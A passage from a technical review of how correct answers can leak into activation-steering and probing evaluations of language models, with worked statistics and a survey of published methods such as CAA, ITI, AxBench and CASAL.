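A weaker push can score above 70% if the model's output partly tracks the right answers but leans towards B. The push then changes only the answers that were nearly tied, and it corrects more of them than it makes wrong. This is a real improvement on the test as written, though it comes from correcting a preference between letters.

Real models fit the assumption only roughly. Most models rescale the activation before the final step, and a vector added at an earlier layer passes through further layers that respond differently to different text. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, tested how much the effect of a fixed vector varies across contexts near the output of GPT-2 small. Along the directions that most influence the prediction, adding the same vector changed the logits similarly across contexts, with an average cosine similarity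 of 0.84.

The argument is weaker further from the output. The 4,400 bits that Tarasov and colleagues fitted into a vector could encode the answers to 2,200 four-option questions, so capacity alone doesn't stop a shared vector from storing an answer key. The model would also have to match each question to its entry. An average over contrast pairs is unlikely to make this possible, but a vector optimised directly on the test items might at least partly succeed.

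### Illustration 3: a direction scored on its own training items

Researchers also use directions to read a model's state without changing it. For example, they project a statement's activation onto a truthfulness direction and classify the statement as true if the result is positive. Testing a direction on the same items used to build it can make pure noise look informative.

Assume that each of $n$ activations $x_i$ consists of $d$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a coin. There is nothing to find. The direction is the average of the activations after reversing those with negative labels, which for balanced classes is half the difference between the two class averages:

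$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} y_i x_i$$

The direction classifies item $j$ correctly if $y_j\, x_j^{T} w$ is positive. Separating out the item's own contribution to $w$ gives

$$y_j\, x_j^{T} w = \frac{1}{n}\lVert x_j\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \neq j} y_i y_j\, x_i^{T} x_j$$

The first term comes from the item meeting itself in the average. It is always positive and close to $d/n$, because the squared length of $x_j$ is about $d$. The second term is noise with mean zero. It adds up about $n$ products, each with variance $d$, and divides by $n$, so its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

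$$\frac{d/n}{\sqrt{d/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

and the accuracy is about $\Phi(\sqrt{d/n})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With $d = 4{,}096$, the width of LLaMA-7B, and $n = 128$, the ratio is 5.7 and the accuracy is nearly 100%. At $n = 4{,}096$ the ratio is 1 and the accuracy is 84%. A held-out item never met itself in the average, so its first term is missing and the expected accuracy is 50%.

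Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, which reduces the effect. A common way to count the directions in use is the participation ratio, which Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, describes as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th principal direction, the item's own term is now about $\sum\lambda_k / n$ and the noise about $\sqrt{\sum\lambda_k^2 / n}$. Dividing one by the other gives

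$$\sqrt{\frac{PR}{n}}, \qquad PR = \frac{(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

which is the earlier result with $PR$ in place of $d$. In the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 numbers per token, Quemy measured a participation ratio of 19. In the middle layer it was 1.02, because a single direction held nearly all the variance. Oskin's smaller models, with 768 numbers per token, had about ten effective dimensions in the middle and seventy or more at the last layer. The table gives the expected accuracy on random labels.

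| Items used to build the direction | 4,096 equal dimensions, same items | 19 effective dimensions, same items | Held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | nearly 100% | 65% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 98% | 55% | 50% |
| 4,096 | 84% | 53% | 50% |
| 16,384 | 69% | 51% | 50% |

The third column is a rough guide because the normal approximation is less accurate when a few directions dominate. Also, Quemy and Oskin both measured activations on ordinary text, where they may be spread differently than on a set of contrast pairs.

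A low participation ratio also gives much less protection when the researcher trains a probe instead of taking an average. A probe can give extra weight to directions in which the activations vary little, and there are many of these. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that what one layer of Llama adds to the residual stream clusters in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. An unrestricted linear probe can fit any labelling perfectly if there are at least as many independent directions as items. A probe fitted to 128 items could therefore reach 100% on them even where the average direction would reach only 65%.

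Random labels are a good test for this problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task with random labels, and call the difference selectivity. When probes are scored on held-out data, the control score can be very close to chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 0.498 and 0.502 on a task where chance was 0.5.

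Cross-validation prevents the inflation only if it covers every step that uses labels. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give a constructed example with 60 random labels and 10,000 noise variables. An analyst who picks the most promising variables using all 60 labels and cross-validates only the classifier gets a score of 93.3%. Repeating the selection inside each training fold lowers the score to 51.7%.

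### Illustration 4: choosing the layer and strength by test score

Suppose a researcher tries ten strengths at each of 32 layers, 320 settings in all, and reports the best test score. Assume that every setting is useless, so the model answers two-option questions correctly half the time under each one, and that results are independent across settings.

On 200 items, one setting's score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or 3.5 points. The largest of 320 independent normal draws averages about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting scores about $50 + 2.9 \times 3.5 \approx 60\%$. On 2,000 items, the standard deviation is 1.1 points and the best score is about 53%. On new items, the best setting's score would fall back to 50%.

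Identifying one setting out of 320 takes at most $\log_2 320 = 8.3$ bits. Russo and Zou's limit is then 62% for 200 items and 53.8% for 2,000, a little above the direct calculation in both cases. Useful settings can have inflated scores too. Baygin and colleagues calculate that on 200 items, the best of 50 independent methods, each with a true accuracy of 86%, will score an average of 91.2%.

Independence between settings is the least realistic assumption here. Layer 14 at strength 2 will often give the same answers as layer 15 at strength 2, and chance affects the scores of such similar settings in similar ways. If the test happens to contain easy questions, all the scores go up and no setting gains an advantage. The search can raise the best score only by exploiting differences between settings.

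For example, suppose any two of the 320 useless settings give the same answer on 95% of the items. The correlation between their results is then $2 \times 0.95 - 1 = 0.9$, which multiplies the spread between their scores by $\sqrt{1 - 0.9} \approx 0.32$. The best score on 200 items falls from 60% to about 53%, the same drop that a test ten times as long would produce.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers in pairs and found this kind of similarity. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Models from a random search over 320 training configurations were also far more alike than chance would predict. This similarity may partly explain why replication studies found little harm from years of reusing popular image benchmarks.

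Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the inflation in their own tool, which searches for the best model for a dataset. The tool had scored every candidate on the test items and reported the highest score. In searches of up to 80 candidates, the measured inflation was 0.27 points, while a formula that treats the candidates as independent put it at up to 1.30 points. The figures differ partly because Zhang and Zhao compared the best test score with that of an already well-chosen candidate, whereas the formula starts from the average candidate.

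An error of that size still matters when methods have similar scores. The tool beat two competitors on 37.5% of datasets when choices were made on test items, but on only 32.7% when they were made on separate validation items. Two thirds of the classification datasets had no inflation, and the worst had 3.25 points.

Inflation also shrinks when one setting is clearly better than the rest, because luck then rarely decides the winner. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) similarly concludes that the bias builds up while candidates are still competing and becomes negligible once a leader has emerged. Inflation from picking a single winner is therefore largest when the settings are nearly equal in quality and the test is small.

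Combining settings can inflate a score more than picking one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a procedure that generates random predictors, keeps those that beat 50% on the test, and takes their majority vote. With 320 independent predictors and 200 items, the predictors kept average about 53%, but their majority vote scores roughly 76% on the same items. As in Illustration 3, the inflation grows with the square root of the ratio of combined predictors to items, because the vote is a direction fitted to test answers. A researcher who averages the steering vectors that did well on the test may inflate the score in a similar way without intending to.

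Detailed scores can even reveal every test answer. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, submitted carefully chosen guesses to a cancer-screening competition and worked out the test answers from the scores. He reached a perfect score in the first stage without training a classifier.

### Severity and ease of detection

The table ranks the four routes by the highest score a useless method reaches in the illustrations, which all use two-option questions. The order of the middle two depends on the assumptions. With 19 effective dimensions, an average direction scored on the 128 items it was built from gains less than a shared vector on a test where 70% of the answers are A. The ranking for detection assumes that the person checking can rerun the method.

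| Severity | Where test answers enter | Score without skill | Check | Ease of detection (1 = easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A vector built from each item's own answer | 100% | Try to build the vector for a question with no recorded answer | 2 |
| 2 | A direction scored on its own training items | Nearly 100% for 128 items in 4,096 equal dimensions; 65% in 19 | Score the direction on new items | 1 |
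| 3 | A shared vector on a test with uneven answers | 70% if 70% of answers are A | Swap the options, and compare with always answering A | 3 |
| 4 | The best of 320 settings by test score | 60% on 200 items; 53% on 2,000, less if settings are alike | Count every setting tried, and score the winner on new items | 4 |

Choosing settings by test score is the hardest leak to detect because its effect is small enough to pass for a modest real gain, and results tables rarely list the rejected settings. A statistically significant result does not rule it out. In Zhang and Zhao's original comparison on 513 datasets, their tool beat one competitor with a p-value of about $10^{-45}$. After they stopped using the test items for selection and gave all the tools equal computing time, their tool did not differ significantly from either competitor.

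## Where published steering methods use correct answers

The steering methods described here all build their directions from items kept separate from the test items. They differ more in how researchers chose the layer and steering strength, where a leak is hardest to detect. In many of these papers, the "correct answer" is a behaviour or concept that the researchers want the model to express. It plays the same role as a factual answer because the score depends on it.

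### Building contrast pairs

For each behaviour, Panickssery and colleagues built a CAA vector from 290 to 1,000 two-option questions and held back another 50 for testing. This keeps individual test answers out of the vector, but because both sets have the same format, the vector can still pick up patterns they share, such as an uneven split between A and B answers.

ITI needs a more careful split because TruthfulQA has several answers to each question, on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false. A random split of the question-answer pairs could put one true answer about what happens when you smash a mirror in the training part and a close paraphrase in the test part. Li and colleagues avoided this in their main results by splitting the questions instead, half into a development set and half into a test set. They trained the probes on four fifths of the development set, used the remaining fifth to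 rank the attention heads, and computed the directions from the whole development set. They then swapped the two halves, so every question was scored using directions built without it.

The preliminary probing experiment, which produced the 83.3% accuracy for the best head, seems to have split the data by pair instead. That figure may therefore be a little high, but it doesn't affect the steering scores.

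*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using 72 positive and 72 negative training texts for each. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts, with instructions to include the concept. The negative texts are ordinary responses from the model to be steered. The two groups therefore differ in author as well as in concept, and a direction computed from them may include some of the difference between the two models' styles. The answer letter in CAA creates a similar problem. Wu and colleagues added harder negatives, also written by GPT-4o-mini, to the concept detection tests but not to the training texts, so authorship alone could not separate all the test texts.

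### Sorting a model's own runs

Some methods build their pairs from the model's successes and failures rather than from written options. In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) did this for three tasks: working out who received the groceries in a short sentence, simple deductions from the bAbI dataset, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They recorded activations while the model worked on training questions, and used the runs that ended in the right answer as positive examples. They also balanced the right answers across the possible labels so that the vector would not favour one of them.

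The negative examples were harder to define. One option was to use runs that ended in a wrong answer, but Højer and colleagues point out that such a run may contain no error. If the model writes that John gave the groceries to Carl when the dataset expects Mary, the sentence is still reasonable. Their other option was to use strings of 75 random characters. These need no labels, but the resulting vector includes every difference between a solved problem and gibberish, and good reasoning may be only a small part of that.

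Both versions use correct answers to sort the runs, which is legitimate because the runs come from the training split. Sorting runs on test questions the same way would leak the test labels.

CASAL, a method from Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) for making a model decline questions it can't answer, sorts questions instead of runs. The model answers each training question ten times, and Yang and colleagues compare its answers with the recorded correct one. They label a question "known" if at least seven answers are right and "unknown" if at least seven are wrong, and drop the rest. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the question. The text contains no answer at that point, so the vector can't pick up an answer's wording or letter. The vector still depends on correct answers because they determine how the questions are sorted.

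### Fixing the sign of a direction

A few methods find an axis without labels but then need labels to decide which end is which. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that gives the two members of a pair opposite truth values, without using information about which member is true. Li and colleagues tried CCS as an alternative within ITI. They used labels to make sure that each pair contained one true and one false answer, and again to pick the truthful end of the direction, so this version of CCS was less independent of the correct answers than it may appear.

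Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most, but it also leaves the sign of that axis ambiguous. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of five steering methods, settles the sign before any test question is used by checking that the axis points towards the positive examples.

Højer and colleagues also report results with PCA vectors. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B-Instruct became more accurate when the vector was subtracted (negative strengths). This isn't suspicious, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. But choosing the sign from the test curve uses test answers. The sign is only one bit, and a handful of training questions would usually be enough to choose it.

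### Choosing the layer and the strength

Panickssery and colleagues report that they chose the layer for CAA by trying every layer with strengths of 1 and −1 and measuring the effect on the same 50 test questions per behaviour that they used for the reported scores. This is leakage as defined earlier, because they used the answers to scored questions to help choose the intervention.

It can't account for most of the result, however. Choosing one of the 32 layers in the 7B model conveys at most five bits. They used layer 13 for all seven behaviours, so those five bits are spread over 350 test questions. An average of probabilities varies no more than a count of right answers, so Russo and Zou's limit applies:

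$$0.59\sqrt{\frac{5}{350}} \approx 0.07$$

Adding the vector to the 13B model raised the probability of the targeted behaviour from 0.51 to 0.68, averaged over all seven behaviours. Even in the worst case, the choice of layer would explain less than half of that gain, and the real inflation is probably much smaller. Neighbouring layers gave similar results, and in the 13B model layer 14 or 15 usually did best on the test questions, while the published scores are for layer 13.

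ITI has a smaller gap of the same kind. Li and colleagues chose the number of heads and the intervention strength using 81 TruthfulQA questions, then ran the two-fold evaluation. The halves they describe cover the whole benchmark, and they don't mention removing the 81. If those questions stayed in, about a tenth of the scored questions were also used to choose these two settings. Even if this raised the score on those 81 by ten points, which would be a lot, the overall score would rise by about one point, compared with ITI's gain of 11.8 points on LLaMA-7B in the two-fold evaluation.

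Results on other benchmarks are better evidence than this arithmetic. Li and colleagues applied the directions and settings from TruthfulQA unchanged to three other benchmarks. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy for LLaMA-7B.

| Questions | Without ITI | With ITI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 25.7% | 28.8% | 3.1 |
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% | 4.7 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% | 1.5 |
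| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% | 4.5 |

If leaked TruthfulQA answers had produced most of the gain, it should have been larger on TruthfulQA than elsewhere. On this measure it wasn't. (ITI's much bigger gains are for answers that the model writes itself, and the comparison doesn't cover those.)

Højer and colleagues used the middle layer, following earlier work, and varied only the strength. They generally tried values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and a range from −3 to 3 for Mistral. They describe a training split for the vectors and a test split for the scores, and they plot accuracy against strength. The full curve is more informative than its highest point alone because it shows whether neighbouring strengths give similar accuracy. On GSM8K the accuracies don't agree well, and Højer and colleagues call the trend line jagged, so a single high point on it may well be luck.

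They also applied the bAbI vector to GSM8K and found an almost identical increase in accuracy, which makes it implausible that the vector carried GSM8K answers. This result doesn't test the choice of strength, since the useful strength still came from the GSM8K curve.

The two benchmarks keep selection and scoring separate. For each concept in AxBench, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions and tried 14 steering strengths. They picked the best strength on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. A language model rates how well each response expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is, and the combined score runs from 0 to 2.

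The split matters more here than in CAA because AxBench chooses a strength separately for each concept. Choosing one of 14 strengths conveys up to 3.8 bits. If the same five instructions had been used both to choose the strength and to score the method, Russo and Zou's limit on the inflation would be 1.03 on the 0–2 scale, which is more than the best method's average score of 0.894. Averaging over 500 concepts would not remove the inflation, because each concept's score would have its own. However, the split leaves only five instructions for choosing the strength, so the choice will sometimes be poor. Prompting and ordinary finetuning avoid this handicap because they have no strength to choose.

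AxBench technically breaks the rule that every data-dependent step should use only training items, in one step. Wu and colleagues multiply each steering strength by the largest activation found in the evaluation texts for concept detection. This step uses no labels, and they score steering on a separate set of instructions. The step resembles the rescaling that Sharma found to be nearly harmless.

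Siu and colleagues divide each main dataset into 40% for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. For methods with an adjustable strength, they try seven whole-number strengths at every second layer in the middle of the network, roughly 60 settings in a 32-layer model, and choose among them by accuracy on the validation items. They rightly worry that a direction may reflect an accidental pattern and do well on held-out data without controlling the behaviour. Part of their remedy is to run the experiments on a fifth of each dataset. This probably saves computing time more than it guards against the problem, because a random fifth would contain the same accidental patterns as the whole.

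Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, mostly did not search for the best layer or strength. They took layer 13 from earlier work and used a strength of 1 in most experiments. They built each CAA vector from 250 items and scored it on 500 others. The earlier work had used the same model and datasets, so answers in those datasets may have influenced the choice of layer, but this is a very weak route for leakage.

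*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models, searching widely and reporting the best result. One method, the function vector, is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads as the model reads worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations. Adding the vector should make the model perform the task without the examples. The method uses correct answers both in the worked examples and in selecting the heads, which are ranked by how well each head's output restores the correct answer in a scrambled prompt.

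For each model and task, Da Silva and colleagues tried eight numbers of heads and eight strengths at every layer, or 2,048 settings in a 32-layer model, with 50 test word pairs per task. In 52% of model-task combinations, function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give, compared with 20% of combinations at close to the original settings. The search probably inflated the 52% somewhat, but the researchers present it as an optimistic estimate. They conclude that these methods are unreliable, and correcting the inflation would strengthen that conclusion.

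| Work | Items behind the direction | How the layer and strength were chosen | Items scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | 290 to 1,000 questions per behaviour | Layer by effect on the test questions; strength of ±1 in the sweep | 50 per behaviour |
| Li and colleagues | Half of the TruthfulQA questions | Heads within that half; number of heads and strength on 81 questions | The other half, then swapped |
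| Højer and colleagues | Training split | Middle layer; strength varied on the test split | Test split |
| Wu and colleagues | 144 texts per concept | Layers set in advance; strength on five instructions | Five other instructions |
| Siu and colleagues | 40% of each dataset | A separate 10% | Items from the remaining 50% |
| Braun and colleagues | 250 per dataset | Layer from earlier work; strength mostly 1 | 500 per dataset |
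| Da Silva and colleagues (function vectors) | Worked examples | Best test score | 50 word pairs per task |

### Deciding which items to steer

Most of these methods steer every test item. Siu and colleagues also include a conditional method, CAST, which steers only some prompts. It compares the prompt's activations with a condition vector chosen beforehand and steers if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. A user could do the same with a new prompt without knowing the correct answer. Oracle gating would instead use the answer key to decide which prompts to steer.

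Yang and colleagues found that CAA reduced made-up answers to unknown questions about as well as CASAL did, but it also lowered accuracy on questions the model had been able to answer. If they had used oracle gating, steering only the questions that the recorded answers showed to be unknown, the results would not have shown this drop in accuracy, and a user could not have reproduced them. They do sort the test questions into known and unknown when they report scores, but this is legitimate because the sorting comes after the model has responded and doesn't change how it runs.

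### Scoring with the answer list

Every method needs correct answers for scoring, and this usually causes no trouble. On the grocery and bAbI tasks, Højer and colleagues also used them to build a fixed list of responses, containing all the answers in the dataset, and compared the probabilities the model gave to each. They did this because smaller models often wrap the right answer in extra words, which an exact match would count as wrong. A user with a new question wouldn't have this list, and if it held four animals, picking one at random would score 25%.

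The steered and unsteered models both benefit from the list of responses, so the list alone doesn't explain a gain from steering. A gain means the steered model chose better among the listed responses, which may not carry over to freely written answers. On GSM8K, the model wrote out full solutions without the list.

### Representation finetuning

Representation finetuning (ReFT) learns an intervention by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced it in *ReFT* (2024). The main version, LoReFT, learns a small function of the activation, so the change differs from one question to the next. This is not a per-item leak, because the function's only input is the activation. In AxBench, LoReFT had the second-highest average steering score, 0.741, behind prompting.

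"ReFT: Representation Finetuning for Language Models" reports tuning ReFT on development sets that did not overlap with the test sets. It criticizes a considerable part of the research on lightweight finetuning for tuning directly on test sets, which makes comparisons between methods unfair. It also notes that earlier arithmetic training data contained problems from some of the tests. Such overlap is a greater risk for a gradient-trained intervention than for an average over contrast pairs, because gradient training can fit individual examples.

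### Training on material made with the answer in view

Some training methods show the model the correct answer while it generates its own training data. In STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022), the model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each training question, and the researchers keep the reasoning that ends in the right answer. Where the model was wrong, they give it the right answer as a hint, ask again, and keep the new reasoning if it reaches that answer. They then finetune the model on everything they kept, with the hints removed, and repeat the process.

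*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) trains a model to match next-token probabilities rather than finished explanations. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the question and a verified solution, while the student sees only the question. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's on text the student has written.

CASAL applies a similar idea to activations. For each training question, Yang and colleagues shift the activation towards declining if the question is unknown and towards answering if it is known. The direction of the shift depends on the recorded answer, so applying the shift to a test question would leak the label. They use the shifted activations only as training targets, and train part of one layer to produce them from the question alone. After training, the model needs neither the steering vector nor the answers.

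All three are legitimate when the scored questions were not used in training and the trained model receives only the question. The hint is part of the training data, like a label in ordinary supervised learning. An explanation written to fit a known answer may be poor reasoning, but the score on held-out questions will reflect that.

These steps leak labels when they are applied to test questions, for example when a model is finetuned on explanations of questions that later appear in the test. Filtering attempts by the answer key can also inflate a test score. If a model has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly and makes five independent attempts, keeping any correct attempt raises its expected score to $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%. This filter is useful for selecting training examples, but on a test it credits the model with a choice the researcher made. The teacher's accuracy in self-distillation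 also doesn't measure how well it solves problems unaided, because it has seen the solution.

A steering vector can be made from the difference between a model's activations when the prompt shows the answer and when it doesn't. Averaging this difference over training questions gives an ordinary shared intervention, but a vector computed separately for each test question could contain that question's answer.

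### Designs that need fewer answers

CASAL could sort questions by whether the ten samples agree with each other, without using recorded answers. But a question would then be classed as known even if the model repeated the same misconception ten times, and most TruthfulQA questions invite such misconceptions. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the samples with recorded answers.

CASAL matched or beat standard finetuning methods with 640 training examples, compared with their 12,800. Li and colleagues report that ITI can find useful heads and directions with as few as 40 samples. Methods that need so few answers leave more for validation and testing, so researchers are less tempted to use the same items twice.

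Using few labels also makes it easier to test on a different dataset. Yang and colleagues trained CASAL on TriviaQA and tested it on EntityQA, where the share of unknown questions that the model wrongly attempted fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. The 50.7% figure needs checking because it is identical to the one they give for a part of TriviaQA, and the accompanying accuracy of 95.8% on known questions conflicts with the 88.6% they report for EntityQA elsewhere.

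Another way to avoid labels is to contrast instructions instead of answers. Braun and colleagues compared seven kinds of prompt for building CAA vectors. Some leave out the final answer and differ only in what comes before the question, such as an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. No kind of prompt clearly outperformed the others, so the final answer doesn't seem to be essential. But these tests covered behaviour and personality, and telling a model to be accurate may not reveal a direction for factual correctness as easily.

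Some methods in AxBench find a direction without labels. A sparse autoencoder, which learns to break activations into many separate features, had an average steering score of 0.165, and a method that takes differences between randomly paired texts scored 0.127. The difference between labelled averages scored higher, at 0.239, but labels don't guarantee an advantage. A probe trained on labels scored only 0.098, and using labels to select the autoencoder's features gave 0.157, slightly less than selecting them by their descriptions.

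### Whether test answers have inflated published results

Da Silva and colleagues found that one published steering gain was too large because of a calculation error, not leaked answers. DoLa, a method for making answers more factual, favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. The DoLa paper reported that the method raised one TruthfulQA score for Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.64. The calculation treated values that were not log-probabilities as log-probabilities, which can raise or lower an answer's score because of its length. With the calculation corrected, the score rose only to 0.52. That was still a substantial gain for Llama 7B, but most of the other models Da Silva and colleagues tested showed no significant improvement.

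None of these papers demonstrates that test answers inflated a published steering score. CAA comes closest because it reports choosing the layer on the test questions, but no paper in this group repeated the selection on separate questions to measure the difference. Zhang and Zhao did so for their own model-search tool. Without such a rerun, the limit of seven points is only an upper bound on the average inflation, and the actual inflation could be close to zero.

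A missing statement about data splits is even weaker evidence, because the researchers may have used a validation set and left it out of a short methods section, or chosen a steering strength before they looked at any test score. The released code or the researchers themselves may settle the question, but until then the protocol is unknown.

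## Experiments on what answer-built steering vectors control

A vector built without any test answers can still raise the score for the wrong reason, as in the earlier example where it made the model favour the letter A. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports signs of this in real vectors. Models were often easier to steer towards a behaviour when the matching answer had a particular letter, or was "Yes" instead of "No", and the favoured answer differed between datasets. Braun notes that such preferences partly explain unreliable steering even when the training data are balanced. Three studies from August 2026 tested more directly what a finished vector controls.

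### A vector that recovers every missed contradiction

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tried to correct a reasoning failure. Each item in their dataset has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails or contradicts the hypothesis. The items follow four rules, and each rule has only one right answer. The last column shows how Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct did without steering.

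| Premise | Hypothesis | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob. | Bob is a friend of Alice. | Entailment | 99.7% |
| Alice is taller than Bob. Bob is taller than Charlie. | Alice is taller than Charlie. | Entailment | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob. | Alice is married to Alice. | Contradiction | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob. Bob is next to Charlie. | Alice is next to Charlie. | Contradiction | 0% |

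Llama answered "entailment" almost every time. (The last rule is questionable because three people at a round table are all next to each other, but the dataset has no "undetermined" option.) Yuan and Vlachos call the failure widespread because 12 of 18 models found fewer than 1% of the contradictions. But five of those 12 also got fewer than 10% of the entailment items right, so their problem was probably more basic.

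The vector was the average activation over 100 runs in which Llama answered a contradiction item correctly, minus the average over 100 runs in which it answered one wrongly. Llama never found a contradiction unaided, so the successful runs came from prompts that included worked examples. The vector was scaled to a fixed length and added at layer 13 of 16, at every token the model generated.

The right answer to every item in both groups is "contradiction". A run therefore succeeds when the model outputs "contradiction" and fails when it outputs "entailment", so success and the label coincide completely. In the earlier simplified formula, this is the case $q = 1$, and the average difference is

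$$v = 2r + 2\ell$$

where $\ell$ now stands for the label "contradiction". The label term has its full weight, whatever the vector contains about correct reasoning. The vector may also include the effect of the worked examples, which only the successful runs had. Elsewhere in the paper, Yuan and Vlachos describe the successful group as mostly entailment items. That would reverse the vector's direction, but success would still coincide with a label.

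The first experiment added the vector only to items from the two contradiction rules. Accuracy on those items rose to 100%, and accuracy on the other rules did not change because their items received no vector. The same procedure also reached 100% in versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma.

This is oracle gating. Here the rule determines the correct label, so selecting items by rule is the same as selecting them by answer. Labeling every selected item "contradiction" would also score 100%. Yuan and Vlachos present gating only as a diagnostic that shows how the vector performs under the best possible conditions.

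### Cross-Rule Transfer

The main test, Cross-Rule Transfer, has four steps. The researcher first finds rules on which the unsteered model is already at least 95% accurate. She then steers every item from those rules, without gating. Next, she measures how much accuracy falls and counts how often the model wrongly gives the label that the vector was meant to restore. She uses McNemar's test, a statistical test for paired results, to check whether more answers changed from right to wrong than chance would explain. Finally, she classifies the intervention as a reasoning repair if accuracy stays at 95% or above, or as a label bias if accuracy falls significantly and most errors use the restored label.

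The rules must share the same answer labels. An ordinary check for side effects might involve asking the steered model trivia questions, but a push towards the word "contradiction" would rarely show up in its answers.

For Llama, Yuan and Vlachos drew 500 items from the two entailment rules. Without steering, the model answered "entailment" 498 times and "contradiction" twice. With the vector added, it answered "entailment" 202 times and "contradiction" 298 times, so accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. Five fresh samples gave nearly the same result. A vector built with principal component analysis lowered accuracy to 44.2%. Another vector, built from failures on MNLI, a more natural set of premises and hypotheses, lowered accuracy to 35.4% on MNLI items the model had handled well.

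The drop rules out a clean repair, but the vector could still contain some useful information that a stronger label push overwhelms. Passing the test would also prove little by itself, because a vector too weak to change anything would leave accuracy at 99.6% and be classified as a repair in the fourth step. A pass is informative only if the same vector, at the same strength and without gating, also fixes the rules the model had failed on.

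The main weakness in the Llama result is the strength of the steering vector. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restores the contradictions without destroying performance on entailment. Yet their table for ungated steering lists 100% accuracy on the source data at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and 68.3% at 1.5, the strength they used. If the table is right, weaker steering classified every item correctly. Steering that only pushes the model towards one label could do this if the model had leaned slightly less towards "entailment" on the contradiction items than on the entailment items. In that case, steering usefully corrected a badly placed threshold. They report Cross-Rule Transfer only at 1.5, so the result doesn't show what happens at lower strengths.

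Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct did not qualify for the test because its unsteered accuracy on the entailment items was only 45.2%. Its vector points the other way, towards "entailment". Adding it reduced false contradictions from 270 to 129 and raised accuracy to 74.2%. The correct answer to every item is "entailment", so pushing the model towards that word raises its score even if its reasoning does not improve. Yuan and Vlachos include Qwen only to compare the direction of the two effects.

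### Controls for a label push

The model writes its reasoning before its label, so Yuan and Vlachos could steer each separately. Adding the vector only at the label recovered all the contradictions, while adding it only during the reasoning recovered none. This is the most direct evidence that the vector affects which label the model writes rather than how it reasons.

They also compared steering with adding 3 to the target label's logit or subtracting 3 from it. Both interventions gave the same accuracy on three other reasoning tests. In all three, steering changed Llama from answering "entailment" every time to answering "contradiction" every time. Accuracy fell from 71% to 29% on one test and stayed at 50% on another, even though every answer changed.

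Some of the other controls are harder to interpret. Steering at layer 2 helped less and turned 3,465 right answers wrong. Yuan and Vlachos also fitted a linear map from Llama's activations to Qwen's and used it to transfer Llama's vector, which raised Qwen's accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%. They think this suggests that both models represent the labels in a similar way, but the vector should also transfer if the models share a representation of contradiction itself.

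As a control, they randomly reassigned runs to the "successful" and "failed" groups and built a vector from the shuffled labels. This vector also recovered 100% of the contradictions. Success and label matched almost perfectly, which they believe kept even the shuffled vector close to the label direction. But random reassignment should cancel that direction on average, so the explanation is incomplete.

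A constant push doesn't explain every result either. On ProntoQA, a test of logical deduction, steering turned all 78 of Qwen's right answers wrong and all 22 of its wrong answers right. If the test was evenly split between the two labels, as the paper states, at least 28 of those right answers were "entailment", and a push towards "entailment" should not have changed them. A DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on two tests. Yuan and Vlachos attribute this to the vector forcing an answer format the model had failed to produce, but a model that always gives the same label can't score 100% on an evenly split test. Either the vectors do more than push towards one label in these models, or some of the figures are wrong.

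### Changing what the letters stand for

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more precise method called Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation. The method is to build a vector, keep everything about it fixed, and then change how the answers to the test items are written.

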